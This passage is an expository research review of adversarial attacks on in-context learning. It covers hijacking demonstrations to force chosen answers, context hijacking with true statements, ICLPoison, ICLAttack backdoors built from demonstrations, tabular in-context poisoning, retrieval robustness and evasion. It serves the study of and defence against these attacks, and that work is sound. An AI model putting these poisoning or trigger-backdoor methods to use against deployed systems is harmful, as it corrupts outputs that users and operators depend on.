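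Researchers haven't settled on an answer. *Learning without training* (2025), which first proved the theorem about prompts and weight changes, still calls implicit gradient descent a "prominent hypothesis". Ott lists it alongside the view that models average over hypotheses. The evidence on how models use labels is firmer than the evidence for any proposed mechanism. Small models mostly use demonstrations to identify a task they already know, while many larger ones also learn from how inputs are paired with answers, even when the pairing contradicts what they learned in training.

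## What happens when the demonstrations are malicious

If a transformer takes gradient steps on its demonstrations, the formula for such a step should predict how much the answer changes when an attacker alters one demonstration. The altered demonstration should also affect queries the attacker has never seen. Both predictions hold for a single layer of linear attention. For deeper networks with softmax attention, the formula no longer predicts the answer, even when the networks were trained only on regression problems.

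*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies hijacking attacks, in which an attacker alters demonstrations so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose. Such attacks also work on language models, but regression networks can be compared directly with known algorithms. Co-authors Johannes von Oswald and Spencer Frei both helped develop the gradient-descent account.

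### One demonstration can force any answer

Take the demonstrations $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$ and the query 2 again. One gradient step from zero, with a learning rate of 0.2, gave a weight of 1.867 and an answer of 3.733. Suppose an attacker wants the answer $-4$ and can change only the last label. With a label $y$ in place of 6, the step produces the weight

$$w = \frac{0.2}{3}\,(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4 + 3y) = \frac{0.2}{3}\,(10 + 3y)$$

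The answer to the query is $2w$, so the attacker needs $w = -2$ to make it $-4$. That requires a label $y$ such that $10 + 3y = -30$, which is about $-13.33$. In the attention layer, this label changes the third product from $-36$ to $80$, while the other two stay at $-4$ and $-16$. The three products add up to $60$, and multiplying by $0.2/3$ and flipping the sign gives $-4$.

The attacker can produce any answer $a$ by setting the label to $2.5a - 3.33$. Keeping the label at 6 and changing the input from 3 to $-6.67$ could also have the same effect as changing the label, because only the product of input and label enters the formula, and it is $-40$ in both cases.

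The new weight applies to every query, so every answer changes sign. The answer to the query 1 is now $-2$ instead of 1.87, and the answer to the query 5 is $-10$ instead of 9.33. Planted mail in a spam filter's training set can similarly change how the filter classifies other mail.

Anwar and colleagues proved the general version, their Theorem 4.1, for a single layer of linear attention trained on random regression problems. After the attacker replaces one of $M$ demonstrations with $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$, the layer's answer is

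$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\Big(y_{\text{adv}}\,x_{\text{adv}}^{T} + \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\,x_i^{T}\Big)\,W x_{\text{query}}$$

where $W$ combines the layer's trained matrices (in the example it is just 0.2). The formula relies on earlier results by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. They showed that, from suitable starting weights, training with infinitely small steps keeps the matrix entries that would add other terms at zero, while $W$ itself never becomes zero. The answer is therefore linear in the planted label, and the attacker can solve for the label that gives the desired answer $y_{\text{bad}}$:

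$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\,x_i^{T} W x_{\text{query}}}{x_{\text{adv}}^{T}\,W x_{\text{query}}}$$

With random inputs, the probability that the denominator is exactly zero is zero. The attacker can replace any demonstration at any stage of the network's training. They can also choose an ordinary label and solve for the input instead.

Two details of the formula limit the comparison with a poisoned training set. First, the label an attacker must plant to get a particular answer depends on the query. A label of $-13.33$ forces the answer $-4$ only for the query 2. For the query 5, the attacker would need $-7.33$. An attacker who doesn't know the query can still do damage but can't choose the exact answer.

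Second, the sign flips for all queries only because the inputs are single numbers. In general, changing a label moves the weights only along that label's input. If the attacker changes the label on the input $(1, 0)$, this affects only the first of the two weights after a plain gradient step, so the prediction for the query $(0, 1)$ stays the same. Predictions for other queries change in proportion to the query's dot product with the altered demonstration's input.

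The theorem also puts no limit on how odd the planted demonstration may look. In a prompt with 40 demonstrations of 20 numbers each and the best learning rate for that size, about 0.66, a planted label must be roughly 14 times as large as usual to move the answer by the size of a typical label. A planted input only needs to be about three times as long as usual, because the attacker can point it in the direction of the query.

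A gradient step is easy to exploit because it adds up all the demonstrations without filtering out outliers. Anwar and colleagues point out that least squares has the same weakness, since its answer is also linear in the labels. So if one bad demonstration can control a model's answer, that isn't by itself evidence that the model is using gradient descent.

### Changing the query instead

An attacker who can't change the demonstrations can still change the query. With clean demonstrations the weight stays at 1.867, so the attacker has to change the query from 2 to about $-2.14$ to get the answer $-4$. This doesn't affect any other query, and $-4$ is close to the correct answer for the altered query, $-4.29$. The attack succeeds only if someone still treats the altered query as a 2, so research on evasion usually limits how much the attacker may change it.

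*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyzes classification when the demonstrations are clean but an attacker can shift the query by a limited distance. If a deep enough network with linear attention is trained on shifted queries, its error under the attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve as the number of demonstrations grows, even on new tasks. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this even with unlimited data. However, the network trained on shifted queries needs more demonstrations and can be less accurate on unaltered queries.

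This protection depends on trustworthy demonstrations, because the network uses them to infer the task, and a hijacking attack corrupts them.

### Attacks on deeper networks

Anwar and colleagues also attacked softmax transformers modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their networks had 2 to 16 layers and between 1.7 and 12.7 million weights. Each prompt contained 40 demonstrations of a random linear rule, with 20 numbers per input and no noise. They used the training method from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which had produced a network that did about as well as least squares on clean prompts.

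No formula gives the right attack on such a network, so the group searched for one:

1. Pick $k$ of the 40 demonstrations at random, and set the inputs or labels under attack to zero.
2. Run the network and measure the squared distance between its answer and the attacker's target.
3. Move the chosen numbers a little in the direction that reduces this distance, leaving the network's weights alone.
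4. Repeat for 100 steps.

The target came from mixing the true rule $w$ with a random rule $w_\perp$ perpendicular to it:

$$y_{\text{bad}} = (1 - \alpha)\,w^{T}x_{\text{query}} + \alpha\,w_\perp^{T}x_{\text{query}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the attacker's target is the right answer, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is unrelated to the true rule. The group measured the squared distance of the network's prediction from the right answer (ground truth error) and from the attacker's target (targeted attack error). An attack that only confuses the network raises the ground truth error without bringing the targeted attack error close to zero.

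Changing the input of one demonstration was enough to bring an eight-layer network's output very close to the target. Attacks on labels usually had to change several demonstrations, whereas changing one label is always enough against a linear layer. This gap seems to reflect a difference between the algorithms the two models implement, but the search used to find the attacks may be partly responsible. A similar search also struggled to hijack least squares by changing a single label, although one label can in principle force any answer.

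Longer prompts made the networks harder to hijack if the attacker could change a fixed number of demonstrations, but not if the attacker could change a fixed proportion. A gradient step behaves the same way, since each of the $M$ demonstrations contributes $1/M$ of the total. Most other methods that average over the data would also behave this way.

The group then trained networks on hijacked prompts, building each attack with five search steps instead of 100. Some networks trained on these prompts from the start, for 500,000 steps. Others had 500,000 steps of ordinary training followed by 100,000 with attacks. The two schedules worked about equally well. Training against attacks that altered three demonstrations gave considerable protection against attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacks changed inputs.

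Protection carried over less well between types of attack. Networks trained on altered inputs also resisted attacks that changed inputs and labels together, but gained only modest protection against altered labels alone. Training on altered labels likewise helped only modestly against altered inputs. It also moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training on altered inputs reduced it very little.

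These gains are hard to explain by plain gradient descent or least squares, because any method whose answer is linear in the labels lets one extreme label determine that answer, whatever the learning rate. The retrained networks probably do something else, such as giving less weight to outliers. Some architectures may do this better than others. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) compares one linear attention layer with one Mamba layer, which differs here only in having a nonlinear gate. After training on prompts with outliers, the attention layer is guaranteed to generalize only if fewer than half the demonstrations are outliers, while Mamba's guarantee holds even when almost all of them are.

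### Attack transfer as a test of mechanism

Attacks can also show whether two systems use the same method. Suppose that one system takes a single gradient step and another uses least squares. On the three clean demonstrations, they give the query 2 similar answers, 3.73 and 4. Now replace the input 3 with $-6.67$, which was the attack designed for the gradient step. The first system answers $-4$, as the attacker intended. For the second, the weight is

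$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4 - 6.67 \cdot 6}{1^2 + 2^2 + 6.67^2} \approx -0.61$$

and the answer is about $-1.21$. Least squares divides by the squared inputs, so an unusually large input partly cancels its own effect. The attack disturbs both systems but hits its target in only one, and it reveals a difference that the clean prompt barely showed.

Image recognition researchers have long compared networks by testing whether attacks on one also work on another, and a survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), includes attack transfer among its measures of similarity. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer, are more informative. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that if a targeted attack transfers, it suggests that both networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

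Anwar and colleagues used the formulas from Theorem 4.1 to attack networks trained in the usual way. Against one-layer linear networks, the attacks hit their target almost exactly for every value of $\alpha$, which confirms that the theory describes real training runs as well as the idealized case of infinitely small steps. Against GPT-2-style networks, the same prompts caused large errors but didn't produce the attacker's answer at any depth tested.

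The group concludes that these networks don't perform one step of gradient descent. That conclusion seems right but limited. Von Oswald and colleagues had already proposed that deeper networks perform GD++, with one step per layer. The attack formulas assume a single step, so their failure is little evidence for or against GD++.

Least squares is a better candidate for networks of this size. The group built attacks on either least squares or a transformer and measured how far apart the two systems' answers were on the attacked prompts. The gap grew with $\alpha$, so the two agreed less on stranger targets. When the attacks changed inputs, those built on least squares led some of the transformers to similar answers, but those built on the transformers led to much larger disagreements. The transformers therefore seem to share some weaknesses with least squares and have others of their own.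 The 16-layer network behaved unlike the others throughout.

The most surprising test compared transformers with the same design and training recipe, differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. Attacks that altered three inputs transferred well between networks with 3 or 6 layers, but worse and worse as the networks got larger. Attacks on seven labels followed the same pattern. Attacks between networks of different depths also transferred best among the small and medium ones.

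Anwar and colleagues suggest that large networks trained from different seeds may learn different in-context algorithms, although they perform about equally well on clean prompts. If so, no single algorithm would explain in-context learning, even for one network design and one task.

### What failed transfer can show

If an attack on one network fails on another, the two cannot both be computing least squares exactly, because they would then give the same answer to every prompt. They could still use the same basic method with different errors, and a search for attacks would find those errors.

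*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happens in ordinary classifiers. In a complex model the loss tends to be irregular, and the search for an attack can settle in a local optimum that exists only in that model. The resulting attack may fail even against the same kind of model trained on different data. Attacks built on simpler models tend to transfer better. This fits the regression results well, since attacks transferred from small transformers but not from large ones, and attacks built on least squares transferred better than those built on transformers.

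Transfer also depends on how the network used to build the attacks was trained. In Springer and colleagues' tests, 3.9% of attacks built on an ordinary image network made a particular vision transformer give the chosen wrong answer. The rate for the same transformer rose to 33.4% when the group built the attacks on a network trained to resist very small changes. Successful transfer doesn't prove that two networks work alike. In *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021), attacks on one image network fooled three others with different starting weights but activated different internal features.

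Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't look inside the networks. They leave open whether the networks learned different algorithms or the same algorithm with different internal settings.

Experiments without attacks suggest a simpler description, in which the networks approximate a regression method on familiar prompts and become unreliable on others. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained GPT-2-style networks on prompts of the same size, but drew all the inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional space. The networks did well on new prompts from that subspace and badly on prompts from the rest of the space, where least squares works just as well. Even on familiar prompts, their error was several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares once there were enough demonstrations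 to determine the rule.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in a 12-layer transformer. When the answers in the prompt were about ten times as large as in training, the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 100 million, while gradient descent stayed about as precise as before. The paper also proves that a single softmax attention head can't multiply two numbers exactly, and gradient descent consists largely of multiplications.

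A hijacked prompt is unfamiliar in this way because it contains inputs or labels far larger than any in training. Attacks may therefore transfer poorly between networks mainly because each one handles such values differently. This makes little difference to an attacker, but it means a theory that predicts a network's answers to honest demonstrations may not predict its answers to malicious ones.

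### Misleading a model with true statements

Malicious demonstrations don't have to be extreme or even false. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in GPT-2. The model normally names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport, but if the prompt first repeats the true statement that Nadal is not good at basketball, it eventually answers "basketball". This took two repetitions in the 12-layer version, eight in the 24-layer version and eleven in the 36-layer version. Harmful training data can also be accurate, like the correctly labelled innocent message in the spam example.

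Li and colleagues explain the advantage of depth by treating each layer as one gradient step. In their model, the rule that separates two classes varies from prompt to prompt around a fixed average, which the network memorizes in training. Gradient descent starts from this average instead of zero. The attacker moves a copy of the query just across the boundary between the classes, where the opposite label is correct, and repeats the resulting demonstration $N$ times.

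Let $r_l$ be the gap after $l$ steps between the model's score for this demonstration and its label. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, each step shrinks the gap:

$$r_{l+1} = (1 - \alpha N \lVert x \rVert^2)\,r_l$$

The group proved that, for a network with $L$ layers trained on prompts of $n$ demonstrations, the best learning rate is roughly $1/(nL)$. For inputs of $d$ numbers, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is about $d$. The share of the gap that remains after all the layers is therefore roughly

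$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right)^{L}, \qquad c = \frac{Nd}{n}$$

As this share rises, more of what the network memorized survives and the group's upper bound on the error falls. More copies of the bad demonstration reduce the share, while more layers or longer training prompts increase it.

Depth has little effect in this formula, however. With $c = 0.5$, the share is 0.500 for one layer, 0.586 for four, 0.600 for 12 and 0.604 for 36, and it never exceeds 0.607, however many layers there are. The formula gets the direction right, but it doesn't explain why the 36-layer GPT-2 withstood several times as many repetitions as the 12-layer one. The larger versions of GPT-2 are also wider, which may matter as much as their depth. GPT-2 may also simply be copying a word that has just appeared several times, as an induction head would.

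The theory matched the results better for the linear-attention networks that Li and colleagues trained on the classification task. As the attacker added copies, accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, but more slowly in deeper networks. Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from depth in their GPT-2-style networks. The two findings are compatible because the set-ups differ. Li and colleagues' networks can fall back on a memorized rule, and the attacker can use only correct demonstrations. In Anwar and colleagues' regression problems, the rules average out to zero, so there is nothing useful to memorize, and the attacker can insert any numbers.

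## The case for calling malicious demonstrations poisoning

In a linear attention layer, one planted label also changed the answers to other queries, much as bad training data would. Several research groups use the term "data poisoning" for attacks on demonstrations, including attacks on pretrained language models. Their argument depends on the demonstrations' effects, so it doesn't require knowing which algorithm the model runs.

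### Demonstrations choose a function

Suppose a booking site uses the restaurant prompt to label 10,000 reviews, changing only the final review each time and keeping the model and the three demonstrations the same. An attacker who edits the demonstrations can change all 10,000 labels, whereas rewriting one review can change only that review's label.

Write $M_\theta(S, x)$ for the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the query $x$ after the demonstrations $S$. Once $S$ is fixed, what remains is a function of the query alone:

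$$f_S(x) = M_\theta(S, x)$$

The frozen model turns a set of labelled examples $S$ into a classifier, and a different $S$ gives a different classifier. This is all that Barreno and colleagues require of the learning procedure $H$ in their games. On this reading, the defender chooses $H$ by choosing a model and a template, $S$ is the training set, and an attacker who controls part of $S$ is carrying out a causative attack.

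Some theorists already describe in-context learning this way. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, treat it as a problem in which the model "implicitly constructs a hypothesis function at inference-time". According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the examples in a prompt "act like temporary training data" while the weights stay frozen.

Taken alone, though, the argument would make the first part of any input training data, because that part selects the function applied to the rest. The first half of an email, for example, selects the function that a spam filter applies to the second half, but nobody would call that training.

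Demonstrations have a better claim to count as training data than half an email does. They are labelled examples of the same kind as the query, so they have the form that $H$ requires, and they can stay in place across thousands of queries. An instruction can stay in place too, but it isn't a set of labelled examples. The claim would be stronger still if the model itself first worked out a rule from the demonstrations and then applied it to the query.

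Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this on seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion weights. They asked whether the model's computation splits into a learning step $A$ and a rule $f$:

$$M_\theta(S, x) = f(x;\, A(S))$$

The difficulty is that a transformer's layers can look at the demonstrations and the query at the same time. To keep the two apart, the researchers ran each model twice:

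1. They gave it the demonstrations with an unrelated dummy query, and saved the vector that a middle layer computed for the last token.
2. They gave it the real query with no demonstrations, and put the saved vector in the same place.

In the second run, the model's only information about the demonstrations was one vector, which it had computed without access to the query. Over 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their normal in-context accuracy. Without the vector or the demonstrations, they reached only 10% to 20%.

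The group also put a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. In one case, the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time, even though the past-tense demonstrations were still in the prompt.

These tasks all had one-token answers, and later work suggests that the split is less clean. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of 30 demonstrations on a model's internal state. A single fixed vector couldn't do it, because the effect varied from query to query. That counts against the idea that a model always compresses its demonstrations into one vector. It weakens the functional argument less, because $f_S$ can use all of $S$ for every query, as some classifiers that everyone accepts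 as learners do.

### A learner that only stores examples

A $k$-nearest-neighbours classifier (kNN) labels a new item by finding the $k$ stored examples most like it and taking a majority vote among their labels. A variant, rNN, uses every stored example within a distance $r$ instead. Neither has weights to adjust or a loss to minimise, so "training" consists of storing the examples.

Security researchers nevertheless call it poisoning when an attacker corrupts the stored examples. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, describe kNN and rNN as learning algorithms and the stored examples as a training dataset. They write the prediction as $\mathcal{M}(D_{tr}, x)$, a function of the dataset and the new item. A language model's answer is likewise a function of the examples and the new item in its prompt.

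Their main theorem gives the number of bad examples that such a classifier can tolerate. Let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up. Each example that the attacker adds, removes or changes can corrupt at most one vote. If we leave aside a small correction for ties, the prediction can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

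$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

If five neighbours vote 4 to 1 for "Positive", the limit is one poisoned example. One can narrow the vote to 3 to 2, and a second can reverse it.

Jia and colleagues used this to compute certified accuracy, a level that accuracy can't fall below whichever bad examples the attacker chooses. With 1,000 poisoned examples in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than that of bagging and 40.8% higher than that of another leading defence. Both defences train many separate classifiers and combine their predictions by vote.

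Another of their experiments is even closer to in-context learning. They passed every image in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, through CLIP, a large pretrained network, and then ran kNN on the resulting features. With 500 poisoned examples, this raised kNN's certified accuracy by 43.0%. The attack still counts as poisoning even though the attacker leaves the pretrained network alone and corrupts only the labelled examples, which someone can swap at any time.

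If a prompted language model also compared the query with the demonstrations, the precedent would fit very closely. There is some evidence that it does. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) proves, under its assumptions, that a model's answer approaches kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows. Kernel regression, also called kernel smoothing, works like a smoother version of nearest neighbours. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), the same research also reconstructed language models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy.

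The precedent doesn't depend on this resemblance. Researchers have called kNN's examples training data even though no training procedure, in the usual sense, processes them. A critic can still object that kNN has its examples before the query arrives, whereas a prompt delivers both at once. This objection is weak for the booking site, which wrote its demonstrations before it received the reviews.

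### The same false rows in a prompt and in a training set

The most direct comparison comes from models that read tables instead of text. A tabular foundation model receives labelled rows, which are its demonstrations, and one unlabelled row. It predicts the missing label in a single pass without changing its weights. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) gave the same corrupted tables to two such models, TabICL and TabPFN, and to three ordinary models that trained on them.

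The attack was as simple as possible. Alparslan replaced between one and five rows of the table, which had up to 2,400, with copies of the row to be predicted and gave each copy the wrong label. In a control condition, the copies had the right label. The test covered 30 public datasets with two classes each and counted only predictions that had been correct before the attack. With a single false row, the average share that flipped was:

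| Model | How it uses the rows | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Reads them as context | 53% |
| TabPFN | Reads them as context | 65% |
| Random forest | Trains on them | 98.7% |
| CatBoost | Trains on them | 52% |
| Logistic regression | Trains on them | 1.8% |

Three rows with false labels flipped 94% of TabICL's predictions and 97% of TabPFN's. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, so the false label caused the effect.

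In this table, TabICL resembles CatBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, much more than CatBoost resembles logistic regression, so the two kinds of model don't form separate groups. Alparslan concludes that the context "takes the place of the training data" and that only the timing is new, because a false row affects the next prediction.

Despite the similar totals, only TabICL and TabPFN were vulnerable on much the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.80. CatBoost's correlations with these two context-reading models were only 0.10 and 0.21. Alparslan also chose datasets on which the context-reading models do well, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models in general.

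TabPFN is especially informative because its last step is a weighted vote over the labelled rows, which its designers modelled on nearest neighbours. When one false row flipped a prediction, it received only 31% of the vote on average. The genuine rows of the wrong class received another 45%, up from 11% before the attack, so the false row had changed how the model used the genuine ones. In plain kNN, a bad example can only vote or displace another voter. Here the context-reading model behaves more like a trained one, in which a bad example can change how the model uses all the others.

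This attack barely affected other queries, changing a standard measure of performance on the remaining test rows by at most 0.001 on average. Poisoning can be this selective, though the result may seem to contradict the idea that demonstrations select a function for every later query. The targeted attack on the spam filter also aimed to block one message.

### ICLPoison, an attack on a pool of examples

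Language model researchers began using the word "poisoning" earlier. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who keeps a pool of labelled examples and picks a few at random for each prompt. The attacker can change part of the pool but doesn't know which model the user runs, which queries will arrive, how many examples go into a prompt or what template surrounds them. A spammer who sends mail to a filter that will later be retrained is in a similar position.

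Their attack, ICLPoison, leaves the labels alone and makes small changes to the inputs. It replaces up to five words with synonyms, replaces up to five characters or adds up to five tokens. To choose the changes, the attacker runs an open model on each example, followed by a dummy query, and records the vector $h_l$ that every layer $l$ computes for the last token. The attacker then looks for the altered text $x'$ that moves these vectors furthest from those for the original $x$:

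$$\max_{x'}\; \min_{l}\; \left\lVert \frac{h_l(x)}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert} - \frac{h_l(x')}{\lVert h_l(x')\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The minimum means the change must disturb every layer, not just one. This idea, which He and colleagues took from work on task vectors, is that if the model stores the task in these vectors, disturbing them should damage whatever the model learned from the examples.

They tested eight models on five classification datasets, with five demonstrations per prompt. On SST2, the film-review sentences, the accuracies were:

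| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |

The group couldn't see inside the two OpenAI models, so it built those attacks on Llama2-7B.

The collapse of Llama2-7B is less dramatic than it looks, because the attacker had altered every example in the pool in these tests. Barreno and colleagues remark that it is hard to see how any learner could learn something useful from data an attacker controls completely. When the attacker altered 10% of the pool, Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST2 fell by a little over 7%, and at 20% it fell by 15%.

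Those figures are more impressive than they look, because the damage has to come from a minority of prompts. When 10% of the pool is bad, a prompt with five random examples has only a 41% chance of containing any bad ones. The spam filter, by contrast, trained on all its mail at once, so about ten bad messages in 1,000 affected every later decision.

It is less clear that ICLPoison teaches the model anything false. The 18.5% accuracy on SST2 is far below the 50% or so that guessing between its two labels would give. The labels in the pool were still correct, and nothing in the attack favours the opposite answer. The most likely explanation is that the model often produced neither label. In the older taxonomy, that would be an availability attack, which stops the learner from working rather than training it to follow the wrong rule.

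When GPT-4 paraphrased the altered examples, accuracy after the added-token attack recovered from 20.4% to 80.2%, but accuracy after the synonym attack only reached 52.1%. So part of the damage came from odd strings of text that paraphrasing removes. That part resembles the effect of adversarial inputs on a trained model more than the effect of mislabelled training data.

### ICLAttack, a backdoor without training

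Attackers normally put a backdoor into a model through training. They add a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, to some training examples and give those examples a chosen label, so the trained model outputs that label whenever the trigger appears. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) created a backdoor using only demonstrations, a method they named ICLAttack.

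The attack has two versions. In the first, the attacker adds a trigger sentence to some of the demonstrations that have the target label. The labels remain correct, so checking them would reveal no mistake. A query that contains the same sentence then tends to receive the target label, while other queries receive normal answers. In the second version, the attacker uses the template as the trigger, putting the same altered wording around some demonstrations and the query while leaving the user's own text unchanged.

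The group tested models with between 1.3 and 180 billion weights on three datasets: film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. The attack succeeded against OPT models 95.0% of the time on average. On film reviews, the template version of the attack succeeded every time against the 13-billion-weight OPT model, and accuracy on clean queries fell only from 92.0% to 90.2%. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The 30-billion-weight OPT model gave the target label in 85% to 90% of cases on film reviews, but in 98% to 100% on the other two datasets.

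Both versions require control over two parts of the prompt. The demonstrations have to link the trigger to the label, and the trigger then has to appear in or around the query. A backdoor in a trained model needs the same two things, and nobody doubts that planting one is poisoning, so the need to control the query is not a reason to call ICLAttack partly evasion. The causative game also allows the attacker both kinds of control, so ICLAttack fits it if demonstrations are training data.

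Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can access the whole deployment, including the construction of the prompt, and that users can only submit queries. These are strong assumptions for a practical threat, and an attacker with that access could simply tell the model what to answer. But the experiment does show that a pretrained model can learn to link an arbitrary feature to a label from a handful of correctly labelled examples and apply that link to new queries, which is the behaviour that makes backdoors possible in trained models.

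### Demonstrations and queries fail in different ways

If demonstrations act as training data and queries as test data, then a change to the system might protect one and expose the other. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, found some evidence of this. They compared three ways of using a set of labelled examples with LLaMA-2-7B:

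- ordinary in-context learning, with eight demonstrations picked at random;
- retrieval-based in-context learning, in which a search tool picks the eight examples most similar to the query;
- kNN-ICL, which combines the language model's own prediction (80%) with a nearest-neighbour vote over stored examples (20%).

They measured each attack by the share of the original accuracy that it destroyed, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Averaged over six datasets, and with the retrieval tool that resisted altered queries best, the results were:

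| Attack | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations | kNN-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: typos and similar edits | 53.6% | 50.1% | 52.7% |
| Query: words of similar meaning | 55.7% | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Query: words that fit the context | 67.7% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Demonstrations: altered text | 24.1% | 31.3% | 77.2% |
| Demonstrations: swapped labels | 88.8% | 88.9% | 65.2% |
| Demonstrations: swapped labels, "fixed" version | 59.8% | 56.4% | 61.4% |

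Retrieval helped against all three attacks on the query, by 4.87 points on average. Yu and colleagues report that it made robustness about 2 points worse under attacks on the demonstrations, and they suggest that the model relies too heavily on demonstrations that resemble the query. This reliance could explain both results, because it makes a model harder to mislead through the query but easier to mislead through the demonstrations, the same trade-off that learners face when they rely on their training data.

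The second half of the finding is weaker than the first. Retrieval did clearly worse only when the attacker altered the demonstrations' text. With ordinary label swaps, it made almost no difference, and it slightly reduced the damage from the "fixed" version.

In the last column, altering the demonstration text removed 77.2% of kNN-ICL's accuracy, about three times the loss with random demonstrations, although kNN-ICL held up slightly better than random demonstrations when only the query changed. By the standards of the kNN literature, an attacker who corrupts the examples behind kNN-ICL's nearest-neighbour vote is poisoning it. It would be odd to need a different word when the corrupted example is in the same system's prompt.

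Attacks that change only the query are already called evasion. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ICLPoison, study evasion in *ICL-Evader*. Their targets are classifiers that consist of a language model and a fixed set of honest demonstrations. The attacker writes only the text to be classified, and can neither look inside the model nor test inputs on it beforehand.

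The group tested sentiment analysis, toxic comments and advertisements for illegal goods. It measured how much each attack reduced the share of bad items that the classifier caught. The best attacks reduced it by up to 95.3 points for negative sentiment and 88.4 points for toxic comments. Older attacks, which normally need many test runs against their target, reduced it by no more than a few points under the same conditions.

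Both "poisoning" and "evasion" can therefore describe attacks on a prompt. The attacker in *ICL-Evader* resembles the spammer who rewords an advertisement. This attacker leaves the demonstrations unaltered and the answers to other queries unchanged, and has to disguise each new item separately.

One family of these attacks is harder to classify. It imitates the format of the prompt so that the model fails to distinguish the demonstrations from the query. The attacker controls only the query, so this is evasion. Yet the model may treat part of the query as further demonstrations, which would belong to the training set under the functional argument. A training run separates a spam filter's training data from its test inputs, but in a prompt that separation depends only on how the model interprets the text.

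### Whether the researchers only borrowed the word

One objection to this evidence is that researchers applied a familiar word to a new attack without asking whether it fits. This is partly true. For example, He and colleagues write that data poisoning traditionally happens while someone collects training data, and that in-context learning has no explicit training objective for an attacker to target. They treat this as a technical obstacle to the attack, not as a reason to call it something else. Zhao and colleagues speak of "poisoning" demonstrations throughout and don't argue for the term.

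The term "poisoning" has spread well beyond demonstrations. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, and includes retrieval-augmented generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. Retrieval-augmented generation adds retrieved documents to the model's prompt, so no weights change there either. But common usage doesn't show that the term is appropriate, and it can still blur a useful distinction.

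The older literature offers a better reason for the label. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) defines poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data. It says such attacks matter because an attacker usually can't get into an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, for example through a public website from which the defender collects samples. ICLPoison's attacker is in much the same position, since the corrupted examples stay in a pool until an unsuspecting user draws on them.

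Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) defend the word "poisoning" in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding some of its actions. In reward poisoning, an attacker falsifies the rewards. Researchers have usually treated this as an attack on training, because most agents stop responding to rewards after training.

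Sasnauskas and colleagues studied a transformer that reads a record of its past actions and rewards and uses it to choose its next action, with no change to its weights. Suppose it has two options with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, and an attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward it sees for the first option. That option now appears to average 0.2, so an agent that learns from its record will settle on the second. The attacker has caused it to learn something false after training ended. The researchers say that such attacks target "the learning algorithm implemented in-context".

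They also built a defence on this idea. They trained the transformer against a population of attackers that were learning to falsify rewards, so that it would pick up a way of learning that tolerates bad data. On these problems, the transformer did significantly better than standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards.

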